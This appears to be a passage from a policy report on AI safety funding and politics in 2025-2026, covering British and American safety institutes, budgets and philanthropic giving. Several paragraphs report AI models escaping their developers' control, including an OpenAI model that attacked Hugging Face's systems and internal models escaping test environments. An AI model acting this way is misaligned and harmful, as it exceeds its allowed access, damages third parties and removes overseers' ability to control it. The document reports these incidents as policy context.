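Three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was addressing through other programmes. But he wrote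 that risks might come "from the models themselves", and that the country must not ignore them. In October 2025, a minister's reply to the House of Lords, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), still listed risks from autonomous systems among the institute's subjects.

Whether the British mandate shrank therefore depends on what one counts as safety. People who consider bias a central safety problem lost a public body that had promised to study it, while for those who worry mainly about losing control of advanced systems, only a word in the body's title changed.

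The American institute lost more. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", an odd task for a body that tests models and one better suited to trade negotiators. CAISI went on testing, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But in April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic, a company the administration was hostile to. In May the Commerce Department deleted from its website a section about CAISI's testing agreements with three companies, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

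That summer the government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI appears to have tested the model in question days beforehand, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision. The documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their models around that time list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, although CAISI is in the same country as leading companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

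Britain reorganised its institute again in July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government abolished the department that housed it. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that the institute moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, closer to the centre of power. The peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that such moves take 12 months to settle, which he reckoned was three generations of advanced models.

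### Budgets over time

In early 2023 Britain gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its institute. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that in June 2025, four months after the Paris summit, the government allocated £2 billion over the next few years to the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The institute's share was £240 million, which is £80 million a year if it covers three years, or £60 million if it covers four. The plan also included up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support national AI companies, and a twentyfold expansion of public computing power for research. The institute therefore received 12% of a package aimed mainly at opportunity.

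The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which makes research grants of up to £1 million. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the British government's press release from the New Delhi summit, gives the total as over £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries, or about £450,000 each. Some of this money is private. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the other funders include Microsoft, Anthropic, charitable foundations and the Australian government's safety institute. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a smaller British scheme that offers £5 million in grants of up to £200,000.

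*Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology industry's trade association techUK, counts more than £700 million for AI in the October 2026 Budget, including over £415 million for "AI security". That label is generous, since only £120 million is for the AI Security Institute. The other £295 million pays for a biosecurity initiative, a national cyber-defence programme and a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, all of which count as AI resilience.

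The projects with the most obvious public benefits get £105 million, about as much as the institute. That total consists of £15 million for a prize for AI that solves health problems, £30 million for local partnerships to help councils and businesses adopt AI, and £60 million for a fund for work across government. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also mentions a procurement scheme that covers both health care and AI security, so the exact split is uncertain. The rest goes mainly to British AI companies and chip design. The institute's share of this package is 17%, compared with 12% in 2025.

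These shares leave out a lot, because hospitals and research councils also pay for AI from their general budgets. The peer Mike Dixon estimated Britain's AI spending at about 0.3% of the £500 billion that the leading global companies are spending this year. That would be £1.5 billion, and the institute's £60–80 million would be 4–5% of it.

| | For the safety institute | For other AI programmes |
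|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2025 Spending Review | £240 million | About £1.76 billion |
| Britain, October 2026 Budget | £120 million more | About £580 million, half of it for resilience |
| US, fiscal years 2024 and 2025 | $10 million a year | Not comparable |
| US, 2026 | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | $5 billion pledged for AI in science |

The American numbers are on a different scale. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, so its funding has fallen after inflation. A $10 million loan from a government technology fund, split across two years, raises this year's total to about $15 million. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose budget rose by $392 million to $1.85 billion in 2026, according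 to Federal Budget IQ. CAISI's regular funding thus fell from about 0.7% of NIST's budget to just over 0.5%.

The big American programme is the Genesis Mission, a White House effort to use AI in science. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the $5 billion will come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, while federal research funding as a whole is due to fall in 2027. Even spread over ten years, the $5 billion would be 33 times CAISI's current budget each year.

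If agencies with shrinking budgets spend more on AI in science, they must spend less on something else. Kovac describes legislators at a July hearing questioning the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants. Safety researchers at universities may be among those who lose funding, but astronomers or sociologists may equally be, and nobody has published a breakdown. CAISI did not pay for Genesis. Its regular budget was flat before the pledge, and Kratsios said at the same hearing that it could "certainly benefit from more resources". Its parent, NIST, has since joined the mission and will contribute through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

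### Applying the four measures

Under the rule proposed earlier, an AI safety winter requires a clear fall, lasting two years or more, in at least two of four things: funding, political mandate, staff and research output.

Britain doesn't come close to a safety winter. Funding rose, the Alignment Project added research, and there is no sign of a fall in staff. The mandate no longer covers bias but still covers loss of control. The £240 million is the most informative figure, because ministers committed it during the turn towards opportunity, when safety was unpopular. The extra £120 million in 2026 came after a series of alarming incidents, so it is weak evidence of how safety fares in a hostile climate.

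The United States comes closer to a winter. Its political mandate fell when the administration changed in January 2025, and will have been down for almost two years by the end of 2026. The only other measure that clearly fell is research output, and only in the sense that CAISI had to stop publishing its assessments in June 2026, so by the end of the year that fall will have lasted six months, not two years. Funding was flat in cash terms and slightly down after inflation until the loan arrived. CAISI's staff is small, but it was small before.

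International politics turned sharply away from AI safety in 2025, and the US government partly did too. If the administration keeps CAISI from publishing until mid-2028 and its mandate isn't restored, the American case will meet the rule for a winter.

### Why the politics turned

Kraus gives four main causes: the Trump administration, competition with China, pressure from industry, and growing evidence that AI is useful. He infers them from what people said and when they said it, since nobody can test what would have happened in 2025 under a different president.

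The most visible cause was political pressure from the United States. Some Republicans suspected that "safety" was a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Senator Ted Cruz accused one AI policy group of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched the Biden administration's "censorship around race and gender". The Trump administration also disliked foreign rules that cost American companies money, and threatened tariffs over them. Governments that wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington had a reason to stop talking about AI safety.

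But France changed its position before Trump was elected. It had proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose models, and about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In between, the French startup Mistral had raised €105 million. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral". Kraus's explanation, which fits the dates well, is that France now had an AI company to protect.

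Rivalry with China had a similar effect on a larger scale. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, Nvidia's shares suffered record losses and a prominent Trump donor called the model "AI's Sputnik moment". Kraus suggests that some democracies saw how far ahead the US and China were and feared that caution would leave them even further behind.

Only the fourth cause could involve socially beneficial AI, and Kraus's evidence for it is mostly about other things. He cites the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic, gains in workers' productivity, polls in which people in several countries had grown more positive about AI products, and the use of AI in war, including a Ukrainian drone attack that Ukraine says did $7 billion of damage. He mentions health care and agriculture only when listing what a less cautious policy might achieve.

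Safety and social concerns often lost out together to investment. In Paris, American negotiators objected to references to the environment and the United Nations as well as to existential risk. The US administration's AI Action Plan proposed removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from an official guide to managing AI risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had reason to complain about the neglect of extreme risks, noted that AI's current harms also got little discussion in Paris.

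The best argument that social-benefit aims displaced safety concerns the Paris summit's agenda. A two-day meeting with five themes has less time for safety than a meeting on safety alone. Ó hÉigeartaigh was concerned enough about this to advise against restoring Bletchley's aims at the Indian summit alongside inclusion and social harms, because mixing them would set the groups behind each cause against one another and weaken the results. He wanted separate talks on security. His worry is reasonable, and the other themes probably did take some time from safety in Paris. There is no evidence that they also took public money from it. When British ministers announced the alignment grants, they even used AI's benefits to argue for spending on safety, saying that people would not adopt AI in public services unless they trusted it.

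### The case that the turn was welcome

MacCarthy, who welcomed what happened in Paris, thinks the word "safety" was the problem. In his account, politicians adopted it in 2023 because they were embarrassed to endorse fears of extinction and afraid to dismiss them. The institutes worked on biological and chemical weapons, disinformation and cyberattacks, which he regards as real risks, but their name made that work sound speculative. He argues that changing the name let them continue useful work under one the public could accept. However, he didn't want them to stop assessing bias, which he considers a real risk that any testing institute should cover.

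Tasioulas and colleagues welcomed the shift for almost the opposite reason. They liked the Paris declaration because it dealt with human rights, sustainability, inclusion and especially work, which they thought a narrow idea of safety had left out. They also took seriously Vance's point that large companies may ask for safety rules because the rules keep out smaller competitors. Since MacCarthy and the Oxford group found "safety" too narrow and Cruz found it far too broad, the term was probably going to lose its place in official documents whatever happened to safety work.

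Kraus, who is more worried than either, still sees advantages in waiting. A law written in 2023 might have required one round of tests before a model's release, which makes sense only if the model stops learning after that. The law would be obsolete if later systems keep learning while people use them.

MacCarthy's practical point has held up well in Britain, where the institute prospered under its new name, but his distinction between real and speculative risks has not held up. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The incident was both a cyberattack, which belongs on MacCarthy's list of real risks, and a case of an AI system acting beyond its makers' control, which belongs with the fears he called far-fetched. It was a long way from human extinction, but it makes it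 hard to argue that a testing institute should study one kind of risk and leave out the other.

### The reversal of 2026

Attention to safety began to return in the spring. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* links this to the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, which made AI's cybersecurity abilities a concern in Washington. In May, American and Chinese leaders discussed AI safety in Beijing, and in September the two countries began a formal dialogue. Their rivalry had helped push safety off the agenda a year earlier.

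The Hugging Face attack did more. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in early August that internal models had escaped from both OpenAI and Anthropic. In late July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. In September, Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought the subject to a much larger public. Robert O'Callahan, who worked on faster AI chips at Google, later resigned because he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

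The policy adviser Jess Whittlestone had forecast roughly this in a 2025 Transformer essay on uninterested governments. She expected that an incident might revive political interest, and advised safety advocates to have proposals ready. Politicians seem to have been less prepared. The newsletter thezvi repeats a story from one advocate who had arranged to meet a single member of Congress. According to the advocate, about six came through the room, asking questions such as "How much time do we have?" At a later Senate hearing on rogue AI agents, senators of both parties appeared to agree that developers should face stricter liability.

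The pollster David Shor found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. He also found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. Even after that rise, it ranked 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

In November the Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. But the poll question combined AI with data centres, and many people who care about data centres are thinking about electricity and water. The results give politicians a reason to regulate the AI industry, but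 they don't show that voters want their taxes to pay for alignment research.

The new concern directly affected public funding in Britain. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the extra £120 million in the context of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use. British law changed less, and companies still submit models for testing voluntarily. Westminster Brief records that in a Commons debate in May, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked whether testing should remain voluntary, since the institute's analysis had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images.

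In the US, the firmest commitments are in the states. In 2025, the year Congress considered a ban on most state AI laws, Kraus pointed to 18 new ones in California. A later California law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 Illinois will also require annual independent audits. These laws oblige companies to do safety work regardless of federal priorities, although they provide no research money and Congress could still override them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect the states to keep moving faster than Congress.

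Federal support still consists mostly of intentions. Six companies signed an accord with the White House in October, and the dialogue with China continues, but the president could abandon either if he changed his mind. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the job needs closer to $100 million, and his Democratic counterpart on the committee would have supported that, but a House rule kept the figure at $20 million. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law, because an authorisation only permits spending.

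Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that Congress is still negotiating the science agencies' budgets and that the stopgap law now funding the government expires on 11 December. CAISI's regular budget is still $10 million a year, even after the escapes, the resignations, the hearings and an election in which AI was a leading issue.

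## Has philanthropic money for safety been displaced by social-benefit projects?

CAISI's $10 million a year is small beside what private donors now give to AI safety. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy people on their giving, seems to have directed about $177 million towards reducing AI risk in the first half of 2026. Gifts to safety have grown a great deal since people began to count them, so social-benefit projects have not caused a lasting fall, though they may have slowed the growth. The best place to look for slower growth is a donor that funds both, as the OpenAI Foundation has since 2025. The foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company OpenAI, held assets worth $167 billion at the end of that year.

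### What the safety donors gave

The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the whole AI safety field spent about $9 million in 2017. For 2019, the careers charity 80,000 Hours counted about $40 million from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. The philosopher Toby Ord thought the 2020 total was between $10 million and $50 million, a wide range that reflects how uncertain the figure was.

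Four funds provided most of the money in 2022. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving and funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave about $73 million. The FTX Future Fund promised about $32 million between February and August, then closed in November when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. Many of its grantees had to return money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about $7 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, gave about $5 million. The four amounts total $117 million, or $85 million without FTX.

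*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) starts from a baseline of $220 million for "strict" AI safety in 2025. On these figures, giving almost doubled between 2022 and 2025, even though a bankruptcy had removed more than a quarter of the 2022 total.

Figures for individual funders are less complete. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that has worked on AI safety since 2019. Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of former Google head Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy.

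| Funder | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $73 million | 184 AI grants listed | More than double the 2025 amount expected |
| Longview | | Over $60 million | About $177 million by June |
| Macroscopic | | Under $33 million, by implication | Up to $100 million |
| SFF | $7 million | $30–40 million in a typical recent year | $20–40 million planned |
| Schmidt Sciences | | $10 million safety programme | New round, total unpublished |
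| Long-Term Future Fund | $5 million | Around $6 million in a typical year | In transition |
| FTX Future Fund | $32 million promised | Closed | Closed |

Several of these entries could mislead. Coefficient had listed only 46 AI grants for 2026 by the summer, which looks like a slump next to 184, but late publication or larger grants would explain it. Longview's $177 million is the difference between two running totals on its website, $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June 2026. A member of its staff put 2025 alone at over $60 million, more than twice the 2024 figure. Those two years would account for most of the $89 million and leave very little for 2018 to 2023, so the older total was probably out of date and the $177 million probably includes grants made before 2026. Open Philanthropy also recorded large grants in the year it made them, including an $11 million grant to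 a Berkeley research centre in 2021 that covered five years of work.

Adding up the columns would count some money more than once, because the funders give to one another. Moskovitz's money can go through Coefficient to the Long-Term Future Fund, and from there to Lightcone Commons, a new pooled grant round that expects to give away around $20 million at a time. Adding up all three organisations' grants would then count the same dollar three times. In 2022 about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income came from Open Philanthropy. Philanthropic money is also mixed with company money. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes a fund of over $10 million that combined money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI with gifts from Schmidt Sciences, Tallinn and two general-purpose foundations.

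The funders also define safety differently. Macroscopic's $100 million may also cover its other interests, which include animal welfare and the welfare of AI systems. Tallinn's priorities for SFF include off-switches and liability laws, but also AI for health care, which is socially beneficial AI by any definition. Schmidt Sciences spends most of its AI money on beneficial uses and on making AI more capable, and only a small part on its safety programme. A strict count of safety funding would exclude some of Tallinn's grants, while a generous one would include much of Schmidt's spending.

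### The social-benefit programmes

Funders announced three large programmes for socially beneficial AI in 2025. Humanity AI, a coalition of American foundations, pledged $500 million over five years to give ordinary people more say in how AI affects work, education, culture and democracy. The Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and other donors promised $1 billion over 15 years for AI tools that help low-income Americans, for example by supporting social workers and public defenders. Current AI, a partnership for AI in the public interest, began at the Paris summit with about $400 million from governments, foundations and companies.

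Humanity AI comes to $100 million a year and the Gates and Ballmer coalition to about $67 million, which together is three quarters of the $220 million that went to strict safety in 2025. If we count only these two programmes and safety, safety's share of the total would have dropped from 100% to 57% when the two were announced, without any safety group losing money. This exaggerates the drop, since foundations were paying for AI in medicine and schools long before 2025 and nobody has a good total for that spending.

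The amount of money that safety and social-benefit philanthropy compete for is tiny compared with commercial investment in AI. Humanity AI's $220 million is less than a tenth of one percent of the $252 billion that companies invested in AI in 2024. Even if all $220 million had gone to alignment, safety's share of AI spending would still have been well under one percent.

### The OpenAI Foundation, one budget for both

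The OpenAI Foundation took its present form in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company and left the nonprofit with a stake of about 26%. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with $140.2 billion of equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, more than Harvard or the Gates Foundation has. It gave about $41 million to over 200 organisations that year.

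The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience, without saying how it will divide the money or by when. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026), board chair Bret Taylor said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, including community programmes and work on jobs. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing, the foundation approved $1 billion of grants in the eight months to December and has paid out several hundred million.

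In April the foundation announced $100 million for its first life-science programme, which looks for ways to use AI against Alzheimer's disease. In September it added more than $125 million for public health data. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) explain in *Public Data for Health* that models can now analyse biological data very well, but that finding treatments will also take new observations. One grant pays for data on how the body absorbs drugs, which AI models could use to predict which drugs will fail. Another will fund an attempt to acquire and publish the regulatory files of abandoned drugs, which companies usually keep private. ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026) reported that the cancer centre at the University of North Carolina received $40 million to collect data that could improve personalised cancer vaccines.

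Mahajan and Trefethen justify the programme by saying that some datasets of great public value may never exist because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. That is a good argument, and it applies equally to safety research, because no single company gains much from a method of detecting deception that all its competitors can copy.

Community groups also received money. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million in October for 163 nonprofits in the United States, including arts organisations, local newspapers and groups that help people claim benefits. The nonprofits can spend the money as they like and don't have to use OpenAI's products.

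The foundation funds safety through its AI resilience programme. In June the programme's head, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. He divided the programme into biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Only model safety is preventive safety research in the full sense. In March, Taylor had described the model safety work as covering independent testing, stronger industry standards and foundational research. He listed three resilience topics at the time, and cybersecurity was added later.

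The foundation has not published a breakdown of the $130 million, so the amount that went to model safety is unknown. One known grant, of $17.2 million, went to SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, for a system that watches for new pathogens and aims to raise the alarm within days. If that grant is part of the $130 million, model safety received at most about $113 million, and that much only if cybersecurity and young people received nothing. An equal four-way split would give model safety about $33 million, which is less than the single grant to North Carolina but about the same as SFF's total giving in a year.

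The four announced programmes add up to about $405 million. Under the equal division, model safety would receive 8% of that, or 3% of the $1 billion. At the upper limit, it would receive 28% of the four programmes' money, or 11% of the $1 billion. The other $595 million is harder to trace. The foundation has also announced work on jobs, weather and crop forecasting for small farmers, voice technology and city services, and some of its unpublished grants may also fund model safety.

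OpenAI's gift to Britain's Alignment Project, which Business Today (2026) reported as $7.5 million, came from the company rather than the foundation, so it doesn't belong in the foundation's figures.

### Why the foundation prefers resilience

Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought making AI benefit society depended mainly on solving the alignment problem. The foundation still calls alignment critical, but now sees it as "only one part of the puzzle". This is a real change of view by people who used to put safety research first, and it deserves serious consideration.

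Zaremba's argument rests on older technologies. Fire burned down cities until people built hydrants, fire brigades and fire-resistant houses. Electric light came to Manhattan in 1882 and caused electrocutions and fires, and some cities considered abandoning it. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing by Underwriters Laboratories and a national electrical code followed. In each case, he says, society became safe by adding layers of protection around a dangerous technology. He argues that AI needs the same kind of protection within years, whereas electricity took decades.

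A second argument is that charitable money does more good when it pays for society's defences than for model safety. AI companies already spend heavily on the safety of their own models, whereas a small hospital or water company can't afford good defences against AI-assisted hackers. A perfectly aligned model at one company also doesn't stop a criminal from using another company's model to design a virus. SecureBio makes a similar case for defences that don't depend on any single company's safeguards.

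The second argument is stronger. The history of electricity supports model safety at least as much as resilience. Insulation and circuit breakers changed the wiring itself, which is the equivalent of alignment, and Underwriters Laboratories tested the products, which is the equivalent of evaluation. Fire is a better example of resilience, but cities burned for thousands of years before people learned to live with it. Zaremba also accepts that models may one day deceive people or pursue their own goals. Air filters and patched software would help against some of what such a model might do, but they wouldn't restore human control of it.

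The foundation also has a financial interest in how it divides its grants. Nearly all its wealth is OpenAI stock, so independent research that found the company's models unsafe could reduce the amount it can give, a risk that health grants don't carry. SecureBio, which tests models from OpenAI and its competitors in a separate division, recognized this conflict and said that the grant would not influence what it says about them. None of this proves that the foundation's choices are biased, but it is a good reason for the foundation to publish them.

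The OpenAI Foundation can also influence safety through more than grants. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who had worked at CAISI, to its board. According to the foundation's announcement, he will also sit on the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI, including the company. If that committee delayed one dangerous model, it might do more for safety than several years of grants.

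### The money from Anthropic

A second source of money arrived in November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, the company plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the flotation price, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion, but they aren't bound to do so. Anthropic also matches shares its employees donate, but many of its 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring.

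Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that AI fortunes could add $37–100 billion a year to charitable giving. Americans gave $617 billion to all causes in 2025, so this would be a 6–16% increase. Her estimate starts from about $370 billion of charitable assets, so donors would have to spend 10% of the assets each year to reach the low figure and 27% to reach the high one.

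Alexander Berger and Rob Reich discussed those assumptions in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, thought giving away 10% a year was "not a crazy assumption", but warned that the total depended on the share prices of two volatile companies. Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, pointed out that even in earlier waves of wealth the rich gave away only about 1–1.5% a year. On Berger's figure of $400 billion in assets, 10% would be $40 billion a year and 1.5% would be $6 billion.

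Reich blames donor-advised funds, the charitable investment accounts that advisers sell to the newly rich. Donors get the full tax benefit when they pay in, but no law sets a deadline for giving the money away, and the manager earns fees for as long as it stays. Berger replied that the funds pay out around 20% a year on average, four times the minimum for private foundations. Reich didn't dispute the average, but said it hides people who leave the money there for life. He also said this generation might give faster, because anyone who expects AI to end scarcity in 10 or 20 years has little reason to save charity for later.

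So far the evidence is closer to Reich's number. The $1 billion the OpenAI Foundation approved is 0.6% of its assets at the end of 2025. Berger suspects the foundation will eventually become a private foundation, in which case the usual 5% minimum payout would require more than $8 billion a year. But its staff has had only months to work, and the rate could rise quickly.

Nobody knows how much of the Anthropic money will go to safety. Berger expects historically large increases in funding for both AI safety and "AI for good". The US treasury secretary said that at least one co-founder would soon donate to a savings scheme for children, so one of the first gifts to become public will go to neither cause.

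### More money than the field can use

In July 2026 Chuzeville modeled what might happen if a good part of this wealth went to safety. He calls the model a scenario rather than a forecast and invites people to challenge its assumptions. It starts with $310.7 billion of charitable assets, of which the OpenAI Foundation holds $221.5 billion, Anthropic's founders $78.3 billion and its employees $10.9 billion. It then reduces these sums to what the owners can turn into cash, what they pay out of that cash, and what part of the payout goes to strict AI safety. Separately, it estimates how much money the field could use responsibly, given the number of capable people in it.

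| Year | Money available for strict safety | What the field could use well |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.22 billion | |
| 2027 | $0.41 billion | |
| 2028 | $6.84 billion | $0.92 billion |
| 2033 | About the same | The full amount, for the first time |
| 2035 | About the same | $14.86 billion |

In 2028 donors would have about 31 times the 2025 budget to give, but the field could use only about four times that budget. Over the five years to 2032, donors would have to hold back about $20 billion of $34 billion, or spend it on training people and building organisations. From 2033 the field could use all the money on offer, and by 2035 it could use more than twice what donors had to give.

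The model's estimate of how quickly the field can grow is bold but not absurd. Capacity would have to rise by about 49% a year to get from $0.92 billion in 2028 to $14.86 billion in 2035. Safety giving grew at almost exactly that rate from 2017 ($9 million) to 2025 ($220 million). But the field would have to sustain that growth from a starting point a hundred times larger, and it could no longer grow just by hiring from a large pool of interested graduates. It would also need many more experienced people to supervise them, and Myers's work on the NIH suggests that established scientists change subject only for a lot of money.

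The model's funding assumptions are the weaker part. In the model, the OpenAI Foundation provides $3.17 billion a year for strict safety, more than three times what it approved for all causes in its first eight months of large-scale giving. If it paid out 5% of its assets each year, 29% of its giving would have to go to strict safety. Model safety's known share of the $1 billion is at most 11%, and probably far lower. Anthropic's founders provide the other $3.68 billion. If they gave away 10% of their pool each year, nearly half of that would have to go to safety.

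Some of the model's other assumptions are already out of date. The founders' pledges were worth $112 billion at flotation, 43% more than the model assumes, and its core result leaves out the Public Benefit Fund. Some Anthropic money could also arrive in 2027, before the model's big jump. Even a modest error in an assumption can change the result substantially. Chuzeville found that one more percentage point of founder ownership would add about $326 million a year, or one and a half times the whole field's 2025 funding.

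If the scenario is roughly right, the field will have $6.84 billion on offer but be able to use only $0.92 billion. A donor who then moved a billion dollars to malaria would take nothing from safety, so the displacement coefficient would be zero. The same gift in 2026 might have reduced safety work, since some grantmakers have had too little money for the projects they wanted to support. Berger concludes that donors with cash should spend faster now, because the gaps are larger today and somebody has to build the organisations that will use the later money.

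### The case for vaccines and cash

Many people think the new money should mostly go to causes other than safety. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing influenced many of the donors, calls it a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity to act on extreme poverty. Berger compares it with the US government's 2025 cuts to foreign aid, which came to roughly $40 billion a year. The AI fortunes might produce about as much. Replacing the lost aid would be a worthwhile use of all the new money.

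The moral argument is that philanthropy is the obvious source of money for people whom voters and markets both have a reason to ignore. Berger's example is a malaria vaccine. The children who need it don't vote in American elections and can't ask the NIH to put malaria ahead of cancer, and their parents have too little money to interest a drug company.

Donors also have practical reasons to fund social-benefit projects. GiveDirectly, which gives unconditional cash to poor households, can grow much faster than a research field. Its recipients need phones, which cost it about $15 each, and it has spent this year arranging a larger supply. Reich suggests that donors who are unsure what to do should give a substantial share to GiveDirectly instead of leaving everything in a donor-advised fund while they learn about philanthropy. Donors can find out whether such work succeeds. For example, GiveWell,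 which recommends charities based on evidence, has used household surveys to check what the bed nets it funded achieved.

Reich defends risky, long-range bets as something philanthropy does better than governments or companies, and he thinks demanding results within a year ruins them. But he calls much of the reasoning about events centuries away guesswork.

This criticism has some force against arguments that multiply a tiny probability of disaster by an enormous number of future people. It has less force against today's safety research, because companies' own models have already escaped their test environments. Berger's argument about neglected people also supports safety research, since the people a deception detector would protect have no lobby either. But researchers can estimate how many children a malaria vaccine saves, and nobody can make such an estimate for a deception detector,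 so a donor who needs solid numbers will choose the vaccine.

The two causes compete least when safety research can't use more money. During the model's backlog years, a donor could fund every good safety project and still have billions for vaccines. The choice then would be between spending on poverty immediately and saving for safety research that might become possible in 2033. Some children would die waiting for vaccines, so anyone who prefers to save must believe that the later research will be very valuable.

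### What the donors would otherwise have funded

No donor has published what it would otherwise have done with the money, but donors' statements and actions make some answers more likely than others.

The Gates and Ballmer coalition is the clearest case of money that probably wasn't diverted from safety. Its members had long funded work on poverty and education, and the programme applies AI to the same problems, so without it the money would most likely have gone to other help for low-income Americans. Humanity AI is harder to judge. Its foundations care about how AI affects society, and a few might otherwise have paid for audits or governance research, some of which counts as safety. Current AI came out of the Paris summit, where safety lost a good deal of attention, but governments that wanted national AI industries would have been very unlikely to spend its budget on alignment.

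Coefficient Giving provides a more direct test because it funds both AI safety and global poverty work. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, and in the same year it expected to more than double its giving to AI safety. It could not have increased both on a fixed budget. Berger says the organisation is spending faster because it expects other donors to follow, which helps both causes. Safety funding might have grown even more without the GiveWell commitment, but slower growth would still be far from an AI safety winter.

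The OpenAI Foundation did not take money from existing safety work either, since it began 2025 with only $14 million. But a foundation that had kept to the early team's view and put alignment first could have given model safety $500 million of its first $1 billion. That is more than twice the whole field's 2025 funding, although the field might have struggled to spend it. Whether the gap counts as displacement depends on whether the foundation would ever have done that. Taylor's announcement named curing diseases and AI resilience together from the start, and the mission he quotes is to benefit all of humanity.

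The OpenAI Foundation is currently limited by staff rather than money. In August its staff described their team as still small and advertised more than 20 jobs, including a head for the Alzheimer's programme and chiefs of staff for both health and resilience. Trefethen, who leads the health work, came from Coefficient Giving, where he had overseen more than $500 million of grants in science and health. An experienced grantmaker can distribute large sums quickly, which may be why the health programmes already have published strategies and named grantees.

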